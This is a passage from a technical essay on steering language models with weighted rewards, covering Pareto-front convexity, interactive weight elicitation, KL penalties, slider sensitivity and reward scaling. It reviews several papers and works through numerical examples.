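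The test also provides little evidence about whether the weights work on a new front. All the comparisons, including the test questions, used points on the six-dimensional version of the quarter circle. The researchers then averaged the weights across people and used them to optimise a simulated allocation policy with a different range of outcomes. One sample question compared waiting-list survival rates of 53.5% and 67.4%, while every policy in the simulation achieved about 87%. Someone with a concave utility might care a lot about improving survival from 53.5% and less about improving it from 87%. This mismatch probably did little harm, because survival hardly differed between the policies.

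### Re-estimating the weights at each step

If weights are valid only locally, one can keep asking for new ones. Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg (1972), in *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization*, developed a method of this kind and applied it to running an academic department. It builds on the Frank–Wolfe method, an algorithm from 1956 that maximises a curved function by repeatedly maximising a linear approximation to it. Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, describes the steps, which look like this for a model with several rewards:

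1. Start at any achievable point and ask for the user's marginal rates of substitution there. One can do this by asking how much of one quality the user would give up for a small gain in another. The answers give the direction of the gradient.
2. Use the gradient as weights and find the achievable point with the highest weighted sum.
3. If that is the current point, stop. Otherwise show the user several points on the straight line from the current point to the new one, and move to the one the user likes best.
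4. Return to step 1.

Suppose the user with the logarithmic utility starts on the quarter circle at (0.970, 0.243), the result of entering 0.8 and 0.2:

| Current point | Local weights | Point they select | Best point on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.970, 0.243) | 0.50, 0.50 | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.886, 0.391) |
| (0.886, 0.391) | 0.64, 0.36 | (0.870, 0.493) | (0.870, 0.493) |
| (0.870, 0.493) | 0.69, 0.31 | (0.915, 0.404) | (0.894, 0.445) |

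After three rounds the user is very close to the preferred point, (0.894, 0.447). The choice along the line in step 3 is essential, because a system that moved all the way to the selected point each time would alternate forever between (0.970, 0.243) and (0.707, 0.707). The local weights at (0.707, 0.707) are 0.8 and 0.2, which select (0.970, 0.243) again.

A steerable model makes step 2 easy, since the system only has to change the weights in the prompt. Step 3 requires mixing the current policy with the new one, and the mixture may lie inside the front. The first mixture above lies inside it, so both of its scores could be higher. Miettinen counts this as a drawback of the method, because the user may spend time comparing options that aren't Pareto-optimal.

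The method converges to the preferred point if the utility is smooth and concave, the objectives are smooth, the set of possible decisions is convex, closed and bounded, and the user's answers are accurate. If the utility is a concave function of the averages and the decisions are the response probabilities, a language model that could produce any distribution over a finite set of responses meets these conditions, but a real network may not. If the utility is linear, the marginal rates are the same everywhere, so one round is enough.

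Progress is usually fast at first. According to Miettinen, the original paper claims that the error at least halves in each of the first several rounds and that zigzagging slows progress near the end. Nobody knows in advance how many rounds the fast phase will last. *The Effects of Errors in the Estimation of the Gradient* (Dyer, 1974) studies what happens when the user's answers are inaccurate. Miettinen summarises the result as slower convergence under certain assumptions, but also describes a case in which the process stops at the wrong point because people can't notice very small changes.

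Other methods use easier questions or fewer of them. Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, ask only whether the user likes particular trade-offs, and prove that their method converges. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, apply a related idea to language models without asking the user anything during the search. They start from a known nonlinear utility, a weighted power mean with an exponent of at most one, which favours balanced scores. The utility in the example above is a limiting case of this family, as the exponent goes to zero. They aim to bring the model's average rewards, less the KL penalty, into the set of points where the power mean reaches a required level. Their algorithm breaks this task into a series of problems with linear weights, each reducing the distance to that set in one direction,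 and they prove that it converges to the best policy. But someone has to know the exponent, the importance of each quality and the required level beforehand, or estimate them from data.

### When local weights lead the wrong way

The utility doesn't have to be strictly concave. Zionts and Wallenius's *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method* (1983) extended their approach to pseudoconcave utilities. With such a utility, a point is no better than the current one if a small step towards it doesn't raise the utility. For instance, the product r₁r₂ isn't concave, but it ranks positive outcomes exactly as log r₁ + log r₂ does.

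Without this property, local answers can mislead the search. Suppose a user wants a model that is either consistently funny or consistently informative, and dislikes anything in between. Let the utility be r₁² + 1.5r₂², where r₁ is humour and r₂ is informativeness, on the straight front r₁ + r₂ = 1. The best point is (0, 1), with a utility of 1.5. If the search starts at (0.8, 0.2), the gradient is (1.6, 0.6), which favours humour, so the first round moves to (1, 0). The gradient there is (2, 0), so the weights select the same point again and the search stops at a utility of 1.

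Starting at (0.6, 0.4) is worse. The gradient there is (1.2, 1.2), so all points on the front score the same with these weights and the method stays where it is. The user is left with a utility of 0.6, the lowest on the front. Putting all the weight on informativeness would select the best point, (0, 1), but the user's honest answers at either starting point don't lead to those weights. A user who applies a sharp cut-off gives the method even less information, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

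## Are the fronts measured on language models convex?

Real networks are limited in size and imperfectly trained, so the fronts they reach could be non-convex in places despite the proofs of convexity. Several papers describe the shape of these fronts, and a few report enough numbers to check the description.

### Response scores, attainable fronts and measured fronts

A graph of helpfulness against harmlessness can show three different sets of points, which papers often treat as one.

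Response scores are the scores of individual responses to a single prompt. In the medicine example, the full list, the general answer and the refusal each have a response score, and the general answer's score lies in a dent between the other two.

The attainable front consists of the best average scores that any distribution over responses could produce. Because a model can randomize among responses, this front is convex even when the front formed by individual responses' scores is not.

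The measured front consists of the average scores of models that somebody has trained or merged. It lies on or inside the attainable front and can have any shape.

Suppose a developer has two models with average scores of (9, 1) and (1, 9) on two objectives, and merging them gives a model that averages (4, 4). The measured front has a dent at the merged model. But the developer could average (5, 5) by sending each prompt to one of the original models at random, with equal probability. The dent therefore comes from a limit of the merging method, since the task allows better average scores. Such mixtures help only users who care about averages.

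### A test for dents

Given a table of models and their average scores, one can look for dents like this:

1. Discard every model that another model dominates.
2. For each remaining model, draw a line between two others, one on either side, and check whether the model falls below the line.
3. Compare the shortfall with the evaluation noise, meaning how much the scores would change with different prompts or a repeated run.

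With more than two qualities, weighted averages of the scores of any number of other models replace the line. A model is in a dent if one of these averages beats its score on every quality.

Whether a front is convex has to be judged with the scores on their original scale, because rescaling them can change its shape. If a straight front runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), squaring all the scores keeps the endpoints in place but moves the midpoint from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.25), which looks like a dent. Taking square roots instead moves the midpoint to (0.71, 0.71), which looks like a bulge. Wang and colleagues plot a cloud of models with a Pareto front marked along its edge. They computed the averages of models aligned from Llama2-7B-chat, using random weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They then converted the averages to quantiles between 0 and 1, so the plot can't show whether the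 original front was convex.

How the models were made also matters, because exact training on weighted sums produces only supported points. In the medicine example, a sweep over weights would show no dent, just a wide gap between the full list and the refusal. Tests are therefore more informative when they use models made another way, such as by merging.

### Merged and extrapolated models

Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, tabulates many merged models. He trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 6,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and, separately, on 6,000 for verbosity, where less is better. Both runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. He then added the two sets of parameter changes to the original model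 in various proportions. In the "tangent-space" version, he trained a linear approximation of the network around its starting point so that the two changes would combine more predictably. A reward model scored each mixture's responses to 100 prompts.

The widest tangent-space sweep keeps the helpfulness change at full strength and scales the verbosity change from zero to five times its trained size. Eight of the eleven models are undominated within the sweep, and they form a convex curve. Starting from the most helpful model, which scores 57.1 for helpfulness and 57.3 for verbosity, losing the first point of helpfulness reduces verbosity by about 4.1 points. By the other end, at 44.7 and 20.6, losing a point of helpfulness reduces verbosity by only about 2.0 points. The rate falls at every step, which noise alone would be unlikely to produce.

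One model produced by ordinary merging may lie in a dent in the front. It scores 34.9 for helpfulness and 15.6 for verbosity, and no other model in the sweeps dominates it. At the same helpfulness, the line between another ordinary merged model at (33.1, 10.0) and the tangent-space model at (44.7, 20.6) passes through a verbosity of 11.6, which is 4.0 points lower. A router could reach that point on average by sending about 16% of prompts to the tangent-space model and the rest to the merged model at the other end of the line.

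Erdogan gives no error bars, but some settings appear in more than one sweep, which allows a rough check of the scores. With both changes at full strength, the tangent-space model scores (51.7, 55.0) in one sweep and (56.6, 59.7) in another. These scores should agree, because the model always produced its most likely response. A dent of 4.0 points is smaller than this unexplained difference, so the table doesn't establish that the dent is real.

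Erdogan also measured how often each model gives the preferred response in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one. He reserved 2,000 examples from each dataset, which gives a sampling error of about one percentage point. Raising one of a model's scores on this measure by half a point, which is within the sampling error, would remove any dent in the sweeps.

A larger dent appears in *PEO* (Liu, 2025), which compares merging with a method that extrapolates from the merged model. Liu trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness with DPO, averaged their parameters, and then added further multiples of the changes that training had made. The table gives results for Llama1-7B on a set of prompts from Anthropic. The cost score measures harm, so lower is better.

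| Model | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 6.31 | −7.86 |
| Trained for harmlessness | 3.93 | −12.43 |
| Merged from these two | 4.11 | −9.55 |
| Calculated: 8% of prompts to the helpful model, 92% to the harmless one | 4.12 | −12.06 |
| Extrapolated | 13.59 | −12.67 |

Neither specialist dominates the merged model, but random routing between them would give the same helpfulness at a cost about 2.5 points lower, which is more than half the difference in cost between the specialists. Liu gives no error bars here either, though noise would have to be very large to explain this gap. On the other four sets of prompts, at least one specialist dominates the merged model. Liu chose this merged model as the best available compromise on a development set, so it isn't an unlucky setting.

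The extrapolated model dominates the merged model and both specialists. Once it is included, the merged model fails the first step of the test and is just a bad model. The dent therefore came from averaging these two networks. The extrapolated model's helpfulness score is more than twice that of the specialist, but part of this gain may come from responses that score higher on the reward model without being better.

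### When other qualities explain the dent

Wang and colleagues also print scores for OPT-1.3B that allow the test. On dialogue prompts, four of their aligned models are undominated on helpfulness and harmlessness:

(−1.86, 0.97), (−1.29, 0.66), (−0.75, −0.35) and (−0.66, −0.58).

These points form a convex curve. The model at (−1.29, 0.66), which was aligned for several qualities at once, is 0.37 higher on harmlessness than the line between its neighbours.

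A two-dimensional graph of models trained for three or more qualities can easily suggest dents that depend on the qualities left out. On film-review prompts, one model seems to sit in a dent because it scores (−0.69, 0.38), while the line between models at (−1.80, 1.21) and (−0.33, 0.24) has a harmlessness of 0.48 at that point. Wang and colleagues had also asked for positive sentiment, though, and randomly routing between the two end models to reach that point would average 0.84 for positiveness, compared with 0.88 for the single model. The mixture therefore doesn't beat that model on every quality.

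### Panacea's convex fronts

In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) argued early on that language models should have convex fronts, and reported seeing them. Their method trains one model, with the user's weights inserted as numbers in small matrices added to each layer. At each training step, they draw random weights, insert them and optimise the matching weighted objective.

They argue for convexity by applying the mixing argument to three kinds of training. The argument assumes that the language model can represent every distribution over responses and that it reaches the maximum for every weight vector. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which is optimistic for a network with a fixed number of parameters.

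One step of the proof also needs repair, because it assumes that a mixture of two policies has exactly the average of their objectives. This is true of average rewards, but these training objectives contain logarithms of probabilities, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. The conclusion still holds. For supervised fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the mixture scores at least as well as the average on every objective. For DPO, the same is true of a policy made by multiplying the two policies' probabilities, raised to powers that add up to one, and rescaling the result. The front therefore has no dents, even though the achievable set may not be exactly convex.

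Zhong and colleagues trained versions of Llama1-7B and Llama2-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness on the BeaverTails dataset and evaluated them at eleven weight vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They describe the Llama2 fronts as smooth and convex across three random seeds. They trained these models on weighted sums, and accurate training of that kind would produce a convex front even if the attainable front had dents, so the convex shape is weak evidence that the attainable front is convex. The smoothness is somewhat better evidence, since a dent should have left a gap.

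They also trained some models with Chebyshev scalarization, which scores a model by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and can select points inside a dent. If the weighted sum had missed many good trade-offs inside a dent, the Chebyshev front should have covered more area, but it covered slightly less. The area below the front was 0.317 with Chebyshev and 0.322 with weighted sums for Llama1, and 0.334 and 0.337 for Llama2. The weighted-sum points were also more evenly spread by the paper's sparsity measure. The scores plotted on these fronts are the shares of preference pairs that the models ranked correctly, so they are weak evidence about the shape of the front for generated responses.

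Another of their results shows that a measured front can fall short of the attainable one. For Llama1, they trained a separate model for each of the eleven weight vectors, an approach researchers commonly treat as the upper limit for this problem. The single steerable model reached a better front, so at least some of the separate models must not have reached the highest weighted sum available to them.

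### Do fixed weights "provably" fail?

Papers that propose alternatives to fixed weights often begin by pointing out that weighted sums can't reach the non-convex parts of a front. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed-weight scalarization "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". This is true of any non-convex front, but it doesn't show that a language model's front is non-convex.

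For the theorem, they cite earlier work, including a survey in which Roijers and colleagues also say that an agent that can randomise doesn't need the points inside a dent. They add that sampling makes the relation between a model's parameters and its average scores highly nonlinear and non-convex, which is surely true but doesn't determine the shape of the front. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, gives the full list of medicines with probability σ = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and otherwise refuses. Its average scores are (10σ, 10 − 10σ). Both scores are S-shaped functions of θ, neither convex nor concave, yet the front is a straight line.

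Their main experiments trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared three fixed weight vectors with two ways of adjusting the rewards during training. Each reported front consists of the undominated checkpoints (versions of the model saved during a training run). The tables average the scores over each front, so they can't show whether it has a dent.

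The results suggest that the gradient-based method did better because the fixed-weight run failed to maximise its own weighted sum. With one training algorithm, GRPO, the gradient-based method averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.980. The fixed weights that favoured accuracy gave the same accuracy with 831 tokens and a clarity score of 0.948. If shorter answers earn more reward, the gradient-based method did at least as well on everything, so it also has a higher weighted sum under the fixed weights. A dent in the front can't cause this, because a point inside a dent has a lower weighted sum than some point outside it.

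The design of the two methods wouldn't let them reach a dent in the front either. One multiplies the whole weighted reward by a larger number when a checkpoint extends the front, which leaves the ratio between the user's weights unchanged. The gradient-based method changes the ratio, giving more weight to rewards that the model can still improve a lot or whose improvement helps the others. In the reported runs, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. If the weights settle and training then runs to completion, the final model is a supported point for the final weights.

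Lu and colleagues found that their methods gave only limited gains on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which shorter responses reduced accuracy. A non-convex region would matter most in cases like these, where the trade-off is clear. Some other experiments showed hardly any trade-off. For Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, clarity rose close to its maximum, and the front of accuracy against clarity collapsed to a single point, leaving no shape to test. The experiments give reasonable support for the claim that changing the weights speeds up training, but Lu and colleagues only assume that the front is non-convex.

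### Dents from limited capacity

The best evidence that real training can produce dents comes from outside language models. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn several prediction tasks through a shared layer. The networks are linear, so they can be analyzed exactly. If the shared layer has at least as many units as tasks, the network can do every task as well as possible at once, and the front is a single point. With fewer units, doing better on one task can mean doing worse on another.

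Suppose there are three tasks, the best predictions for any two of them have a correlation of −0.2, and the shared layer has only one unit. Each task's score is the share of its predictable variation that the network captures. The balanced network scores 36% on every task, and no other single network does better on all three. Equal weights instead select a network that scores 60% on two tasks and zero on the third. There are three such networks, one for each task left out, and choosing among them at random gives an average score of 40% on every task. For any weights, at least one of the three therefore has a weighted average score of at least 40%, so no weights select the balanced network.

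Hu and colleagues prove that, with one shared unit, weights can reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. Under some technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. Two tasks always meet it, because flipping one sign makes a negative correlation positive, so dents require at least three tasks. If the best predictions point in random directions, the chance of meeting the condition falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

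Hu and colleagues then tested this on robot arm data, using a network with one shared unit to predict three of the arm's torques. They fitted 100,000 networks with random weights on the three tasks. The results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, leaving much of the centre empty. Two algorithms that don't use fixed weights found balanced solutions in the centre. Hu and colleagues also show that choosing at random between networks makes the front convex, so the non-convex parts come from using a single small network rather than from the tasks.

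It's unclear how much of this applies to language models. Their proofs cover only a shared layer with one unit or with one unit fewer than the number of tasks, and they leave nonlinear networks to future work. Their tasks also conflict only because the network is too small, whereas a full answer and a refusal would conflict in a model of any size. In larger networks, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the task losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex optimisers on popular benchmarks. Any non-convex parts of the fronts therefore didn't give the more complex methods a consistent advantage, but this doesn't show that the fronts were convex.

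Limited capacity could still matter for steerable language models, because developers often train only a small number of added parameters. In *Panacea*, each add-on matrix has eight directions for general behaviour and one for each quality. Zhong and colleagues tested this design with up to ten qualities at 715 weight vectors, and its advantage over merging grew with the number of qualities. But for ten qualities they report only the volume and spacing of the results, which can't be used to tell whether the front is convex. Their evidence for convexity comes mainly from tests with two qualities, and with two qualities even Hu and colleagues' one-unit networks have convex fronts.

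## Why do equal changes in weight produce unequal changes in behaviour?

If the front is convex, every point on it is optimal for some weights, but a user may still struggle to find those weights with a slider. Much of the slider's range may have no effect, while a tiny movement elsewhere may replace a full answer with a refusal.

### Corners and flat faces

Without a KL penalty, the three medicine responses and their mixtures form a triangle with corners at A (10, 0), the full list, B (4, 4), and C (0, 10), the refusal. The front is the straight edge from A to C. All points on that edge tie at equal weights, but at any other weights either A or C scores highest. Moving the slider within either half of its range therefore changes nothing, while crossing the midpoint switches the response between the full list and the refusal.

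Dead zones can also differ in length. Lu and colleagues use an example with two states and two possible actions in each. Three of the four deterministic policies lie on the front, and their total rewards from one of the states are (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). As the weight on the first reward rises from zero, the best policy changes at 1/6 and again at 1/2. The change at 1/6 is small: the first reward rises by 2.5 and the second falls by 0.5. The best policy then stays the same until 1/2, where the first reward rises by 6 and the second falls by 6.

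Lu and colleagues note that policies between the corners are practically impossible to select, because the slightest error in the weight leads to a corner.

Averaging over many different prompts can smooth out the jumps in a language model's scores. Suppose for each prompt the model chooses between a full answer, which is h points more helpful, and a refusal, which is k points more harmless. With a weight of w on helpfulness, it gives the full answer when w·h is greater than (1 − w)·k, so it switches at w = k/(h + k). This threshold is close to 0 for a recipe and close to 1 for instructions for making a weapon. If the thresholds are spread evenly, the average scores change steadily as w changes, although each individual answer still switches abruptly. If most thresholds are near 0.5, the averages jump there too.

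### Rounding off the corners

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to add a term to every reward dimension:

new reward = old reward + α · f(π), where π is the policy's distribution over actions in the current state.

The function f has to be strongly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions scores higher on f than the two do on average, by a margin that grows with the difference between them. Lu and colleagues use entropy, which is highest when a distribution spreads its probability evenly. If two policies tie on the weighted sum, a mixture of them now scores higher than at least one of them, and the flat edge becomes a curve. Lu and colleagues prove that, for positive weights, exactly one point on the new front is optimal for each weight vector, and that this point moves continuously as the weights change. Every point on the new front is still optimal for some weight vector.

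The constant α sets how strong the term is. If α is small, the front stays close to the original and the winning point still moves very quickly near the old jumps. If α is large, the point moves more gently, but the agent is solving a noticeably different problem. When agents were trained with four values of α on a simulated hopping robot, larger values made training faster and more stable, but final performance fell at the largest value, 0.8.

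On four simulated robots, their algorithm also earned higher weighted rewards than three alternatives without the entropy term. Two of the alternatives were at a disadvantage because they could choose only among five values for each movement. The third allowed continuous movements, so that comparison is more informative, and its results varied much more between training runs. All the weight vectors in these tests were within 22.5 degrees of equal weights, so the results don't show how the method behaves near the ends of a slider.

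### The three responses with a KL penalty

Language model developers usually already include a term of this kind, the KL penalty. When the reference model gives each of the three responses a third of the time, the KL divergence equals log 3 minus the entropy, so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. With β = 1 and a weight of w on helpfulness, the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^(10w), e^4 and e^(10(1 − w)).

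| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% | 4.84 | |
| 0.6 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 8.30 | +3.45 |
| 0.7 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 9.55 | +1.25 |
| 0.8 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 9.87 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 9.96 | +0.09 |

The jump is gone, but the step from 0.5 to 0.6 still changes average helpfulness about 39 times as much as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. The odds of A against C are e^(20w − 10), so each step of 0.1 multiplies them by e², or about 7.4. This greatly changes how often the user gets each response when the two are equally likely, but has little effect when the model already gives A 98% of the time, because A's share can then rise by at most 2 percentage points.

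A change in weight that hardly moves the averages can still matter for safety. Lowering the weight on helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces average helpfulness by only 0.07, but the chance of getting the full list without cautions falls from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 3,000. A developer with millions of users might care a great deal about this difference.

The penalty also doesn't make the weights any better at producing B. For any non-negative weights λ₁ and λ₂, already divided by β, the probability of B is

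e^(4λ₁ + 4λ₂) / (e^(10λ₁) + e^(4λ₁ + 4λ₂) + e^(10λ₂)).

B's probability is one third in the reference model, and if neither weight is negative, any positive weight lowers it. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so e^(10λ₁) + e^(10λ₂) is at least 2e^(5λ₁ + 5λ₂), which is more than twice B's term, e^(4λ₁ + 4λ₂), unless both weights are zero. With β = 1 and weights that add up to one, B's probability is highest at equal weights, where it is 15.5%. Negative weights can raise it above one third because B has the lowest total score of the three. Setting both to −1 would give B 79% of the time, but no user who wants a balanced answer would think to ask for less helpfulness and less harmlessness.

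The transition is steeper with a weaker penalty. At β = 0.1, A's share rises from 10% to 90% as the weight increases from about 0.489 to 0.511. Gupta and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.01 with rewards scaled to roughly 0 to 1, which is equivalent to β = 0.1 for responses like these scored from 0 to 10. Their users choose weights in steps of 0.1, so if the model were trained perfectly, only a weight of 0.5 would produce a mixture of A and C.

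### How fast a weight moves the model

Jiang and colleagues call the rate at which the model moves along the front its traversal speed, v(w). For a problem with a single state, such as a model answering one prompt, there is an exact formula for v(w). Their two objectives both include the KL penalty, so let F₁ and F₂ be the average rewards minus β times the divergence. The formula follows in three steps:

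1. The model at weight w maximises wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂. At a maximum, a tiny movement along the front leaves this sum unchanged, so w times the rate of change of F₁ plus (1 − w) times the rate of change of F₂ is zero.
2. The penalty cancels out of F₁ − F₂, which is just the average of r₁ − r₂. As w rises, this average rises at the rate Var(r₁ − r₂)/β, where the variance is over the model's responses.
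3. Solving these two equations, F₁ rises at (1 − w)·Var(r₁ − r₂)/β and F₂ falls at w·Var(r₁ − r₂)/β. The length of this movement on the graph is

v(w) = √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂) / β.

The square root varies only between 0.71 and 1, so the variance accounts for nearly all the unevenness. The variance is high when the model's probability is spread among responses that favour different qualities, and low when the model nearly always gives the same kind of response. In the medicine example, the speed is 59.7 at equal weights and 0.72 at a weight of 0.9. With many prompts, the relevant variance is the average across prompts, so the slider is most sensitive at settings where many prompts have high variance.

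Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the arc length, the distance travelled along the front. Jiang and colleagues divide this by the total length to get Φ(w), the fraction of the front covered at w. To get evenly spaced models, they choose the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

For the medicine prompt with β = 1, the evenly spaced weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give average helpfulness of 0.0, 0.2, 4.8, 9.8 and 10.0. The weights that divide the front into four equal arc lengths are 0, 0.433, 0.5, 0.567 and 1, and they give 0.0, 2.3, 4.8, 7.4 and 10.0. Half the front lies between weights of 0.433 and 0.567, and a slider with steps of 0.1 has only one setting in that range, 0.5.

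A developer could use Φ to relabel the slider so that 75% meant three quarters of the way along the front. Jiang and colleagues allow for such requests. But equal distances on the graph may not matter equally to the user, and the distances depend on the units of the rewards.

### Finding even spacing by training

There is usually no formula for Φ in practice, so Jiang and colleagues estimate it during training with an algorithm called SURF:

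1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model briefly at each.
2. Measure the straight-line distance between the scores of neighbouring models, and add up the distances to estimate Φ.
3. Move the weights towards values that would make the distances equal. In the experiments, the new estimate counts for 30% and the old one for 70%, which keeps the weights from moving too abruptly.
4. Continue training the same models at the new weights, and repeat.

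For two objectives, the error in Φ provably shrinks in proportion to 1/N², where N is the number of gaps between models, if the point on the front moves at a positive, finite speed at every weight. A front with corners and flat edges fails this condition, because the speed is zero in the dead zones and infinite at the jumps.

Two measures describe how evenly a method spaces its outcomes. The spacing variation is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the average gap, and the gap ratio is the largest gap divided by the smallest. In Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game in which an agent trades the value of a treasure against travel time, 16 evenly spaced weights gave a spacing variation of 1.09 and a gap ratio of 17.2. SURF reduced these to 0.08 and 1.45. With six policies, evenly spaced weights often produced almost identical routes. Merging the two endpoint policies gave an even lower gap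 ratio of 1.04, but the merged policies were off the Pareto front, so regular spacing isn't enough to show a method works well.

The problem is milder in some settings. In a version of the task about fishing and gathering wood, evenly spaced weights gave a gap ratio of only 1.75, which SURF reduced to 1.12.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. One reward model scored the summary's quality and another scored its faithfulness to the post. Each method produced six models, with the same amount of training for each.

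| Method | Spacing variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced weights | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 5.89 ± 1.15 |
| SURF | 0.30 ± 0.17 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |
| Merging the two endpoint models | 1.69 ± 0.26 | 161 ± 15 |

The gap ratio for SURF is very uncertain, because one unusually short gap can change it a lot and each estimate used only 64 prompts. The spacing variation is better evidence that SURF helped. The ranges show differences between ten batches of prompts, not how much retraining the models would change the results.

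The merged models were much worse for steering. With five gaps, a spacing variation of 1.69 means that one gap covers at least about three quarters of the total distance. A user moving a slider from one endpoint to the other in five equal steps would see most of the change in one step.

### Training can create dead zones too

Gupta and colleagues measured the average scores of their steerable model, based on PaLM 2 XS, at eleven weights from 0 to 1. In their main results, the points are spread evenly along the front, both for helpfulness against harmlessness and for two measures of summary quality. The change is much smoother than the calculation for a single prompt with their penalty strength would suggest. This may be because different prompts switch at different weights, or because training stopped well short of the optimum.

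The spacing of the results depended on which weights the model saw in training. When training concentrated on extreme weights, the model for helpfulness and harmlessness could give helpful or harmless responses but not balance the two. When training on the summarising task concentrated on balanced weights, the results at all weights bunched around one point. The summarising model also covered only a small part of the front after one pass through the training data, and further training spread the points out. A range of weights where measured behaviour barely changes therefore doesn't show that the front has a corner there.

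### How few models can cover every weight

If many weights lead to nearly the same result, a developer may not need a separate model for each. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) look for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every weight vector. Their objective is the weighted sum of the average rewards, minus any penalty the developer uses.

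The PALM algorithm starts with a grid of weight vectors but trains policies for only a few of them. The best achievable score is a convex function of the weights, so at a weight halfway between two others, for instance, it can't be higher than the average of the best scores at those two. This gives an upper limit without training a policy at that weight. If a policy already in the portfolio comes close enough to the limit, the algorithm skips that weight.

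In the medicine example without a penalty, training at weights of 0 and 1 gives C and A, each with a score of 10. The upper limit at 0.5 is therefore 10, but A and C score only 5 there, so the algorithm trains a policy at 0.5 and finds that 5 is the best score. The limit at 0.25 is then the average of 10 and 5, which is 7.5, and C already scores 7.5. The same reasoning covers all the other weights. A final step removes redundant policies, leaving A and C.

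Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the portfolio, but it is very loose. For two rewards, with tolerances that allow a loss of up to 20% plus a fixed amount, the limit can be over 500 policies. In their experiments, three to six were enough for small losses on most tasks:

| Task | Rewards | Policies | Worst loss with PALM | Worst loss with evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
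| Maths answers | 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety | 2 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

Each loss is relative to a policy made for the exact weights and is the worst among 20 to 200 randomly chosen weight vectors. PALM had to create more policies than it kept, for example 11 or 12 to select five for HelpSteer, while the method with evenly spaced weights created only the policies it kept.

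In one of their examples, they asked a model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, using a method that combines specialist models during decoding. With all the weight on the first reward, apparently helpfulness, the model replied that it depends on one's perspective. At weights of (0.7, 0.3), it answered that killing animals for fun is generally considered wrong. At (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), it answered that it is not wrong, in almost the same words apart from some garbled text. Lowering the first weight by 0.2 reversed the answer, while lowering it by another 0.5 barely changed it. This is a single prompt, but a user who started from equal weights would have trouble finding the middle answer.

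These results suggest that, for a user with linear utility, a slider with 101 positions may be little more useful than a handful of presets. Kim and colleagues propose a small menu of presets, each with example responses, for users who can't state their weights. Someone choosing from the menu wouldn't need to know where the jumps in behaviour are.

But a small loss in the weighted sum can come with a large difference in behaviour. For a user whose true weights are 0.49 on helpfulness and 0.51 on harmlessness, C scores 5.1 and A scores 4.9. A is only 4% below the best score, although A is a full list of dangerous combinations and C is a refusal. A portfolio of A and C is perfect by Kim and colleagues' measure, but a user with nonlinear utility who wants B, or even a model that averages (5, 5), would find neither in it.

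## What does a weight mean when reward scales differ?

With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, one point of helpfulness counts as much as one point of harmlessness. This balances the two qualities only if their points are comparable, but separate reward models usually score in different units.

Suppose a developer replaces each reward rᵢ with aᵢrᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive. The weighted sum becomes

w₁(a₁r₁ + b₁) + w₂(a₂r₂ + b₂) = (w₁a₁)r₁ + (w₂a₂)r₂ + (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂).

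Multiplying a reward by a constant is therefore the same as multiplying its weight by that constant. The added constants are in the last bracket, which is the same for every policy and so can't affect which policy scores highest.

In the medicine example, the highest-scoring response changes from the refusal to the full list when the helpfulness weight passes 0.5. If the harmlessness model used a scale from 0 to 100, the refusal would score 100 for harmlessness instead of 10, and the change would happen at about 0.91. A user who had chosen a weight of 0.8 would then get the refusal instead of the full list. Doubling both rewards keeps the trade-off between them the same but weakens the KL penalty, as halving β would.

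Added constants do matter when the utility is nonlinear. The user who multiplies the two scores prefers the general answer, B. Adding 10 to every score makes B's product 14 × 14 = 196, while the full list and the refusal each have a product of 20 × 10 = 200, so B goes from first to last. Added constants also affect methods that measure distance from an ideal point, unless the ideal point moves by the same amount.

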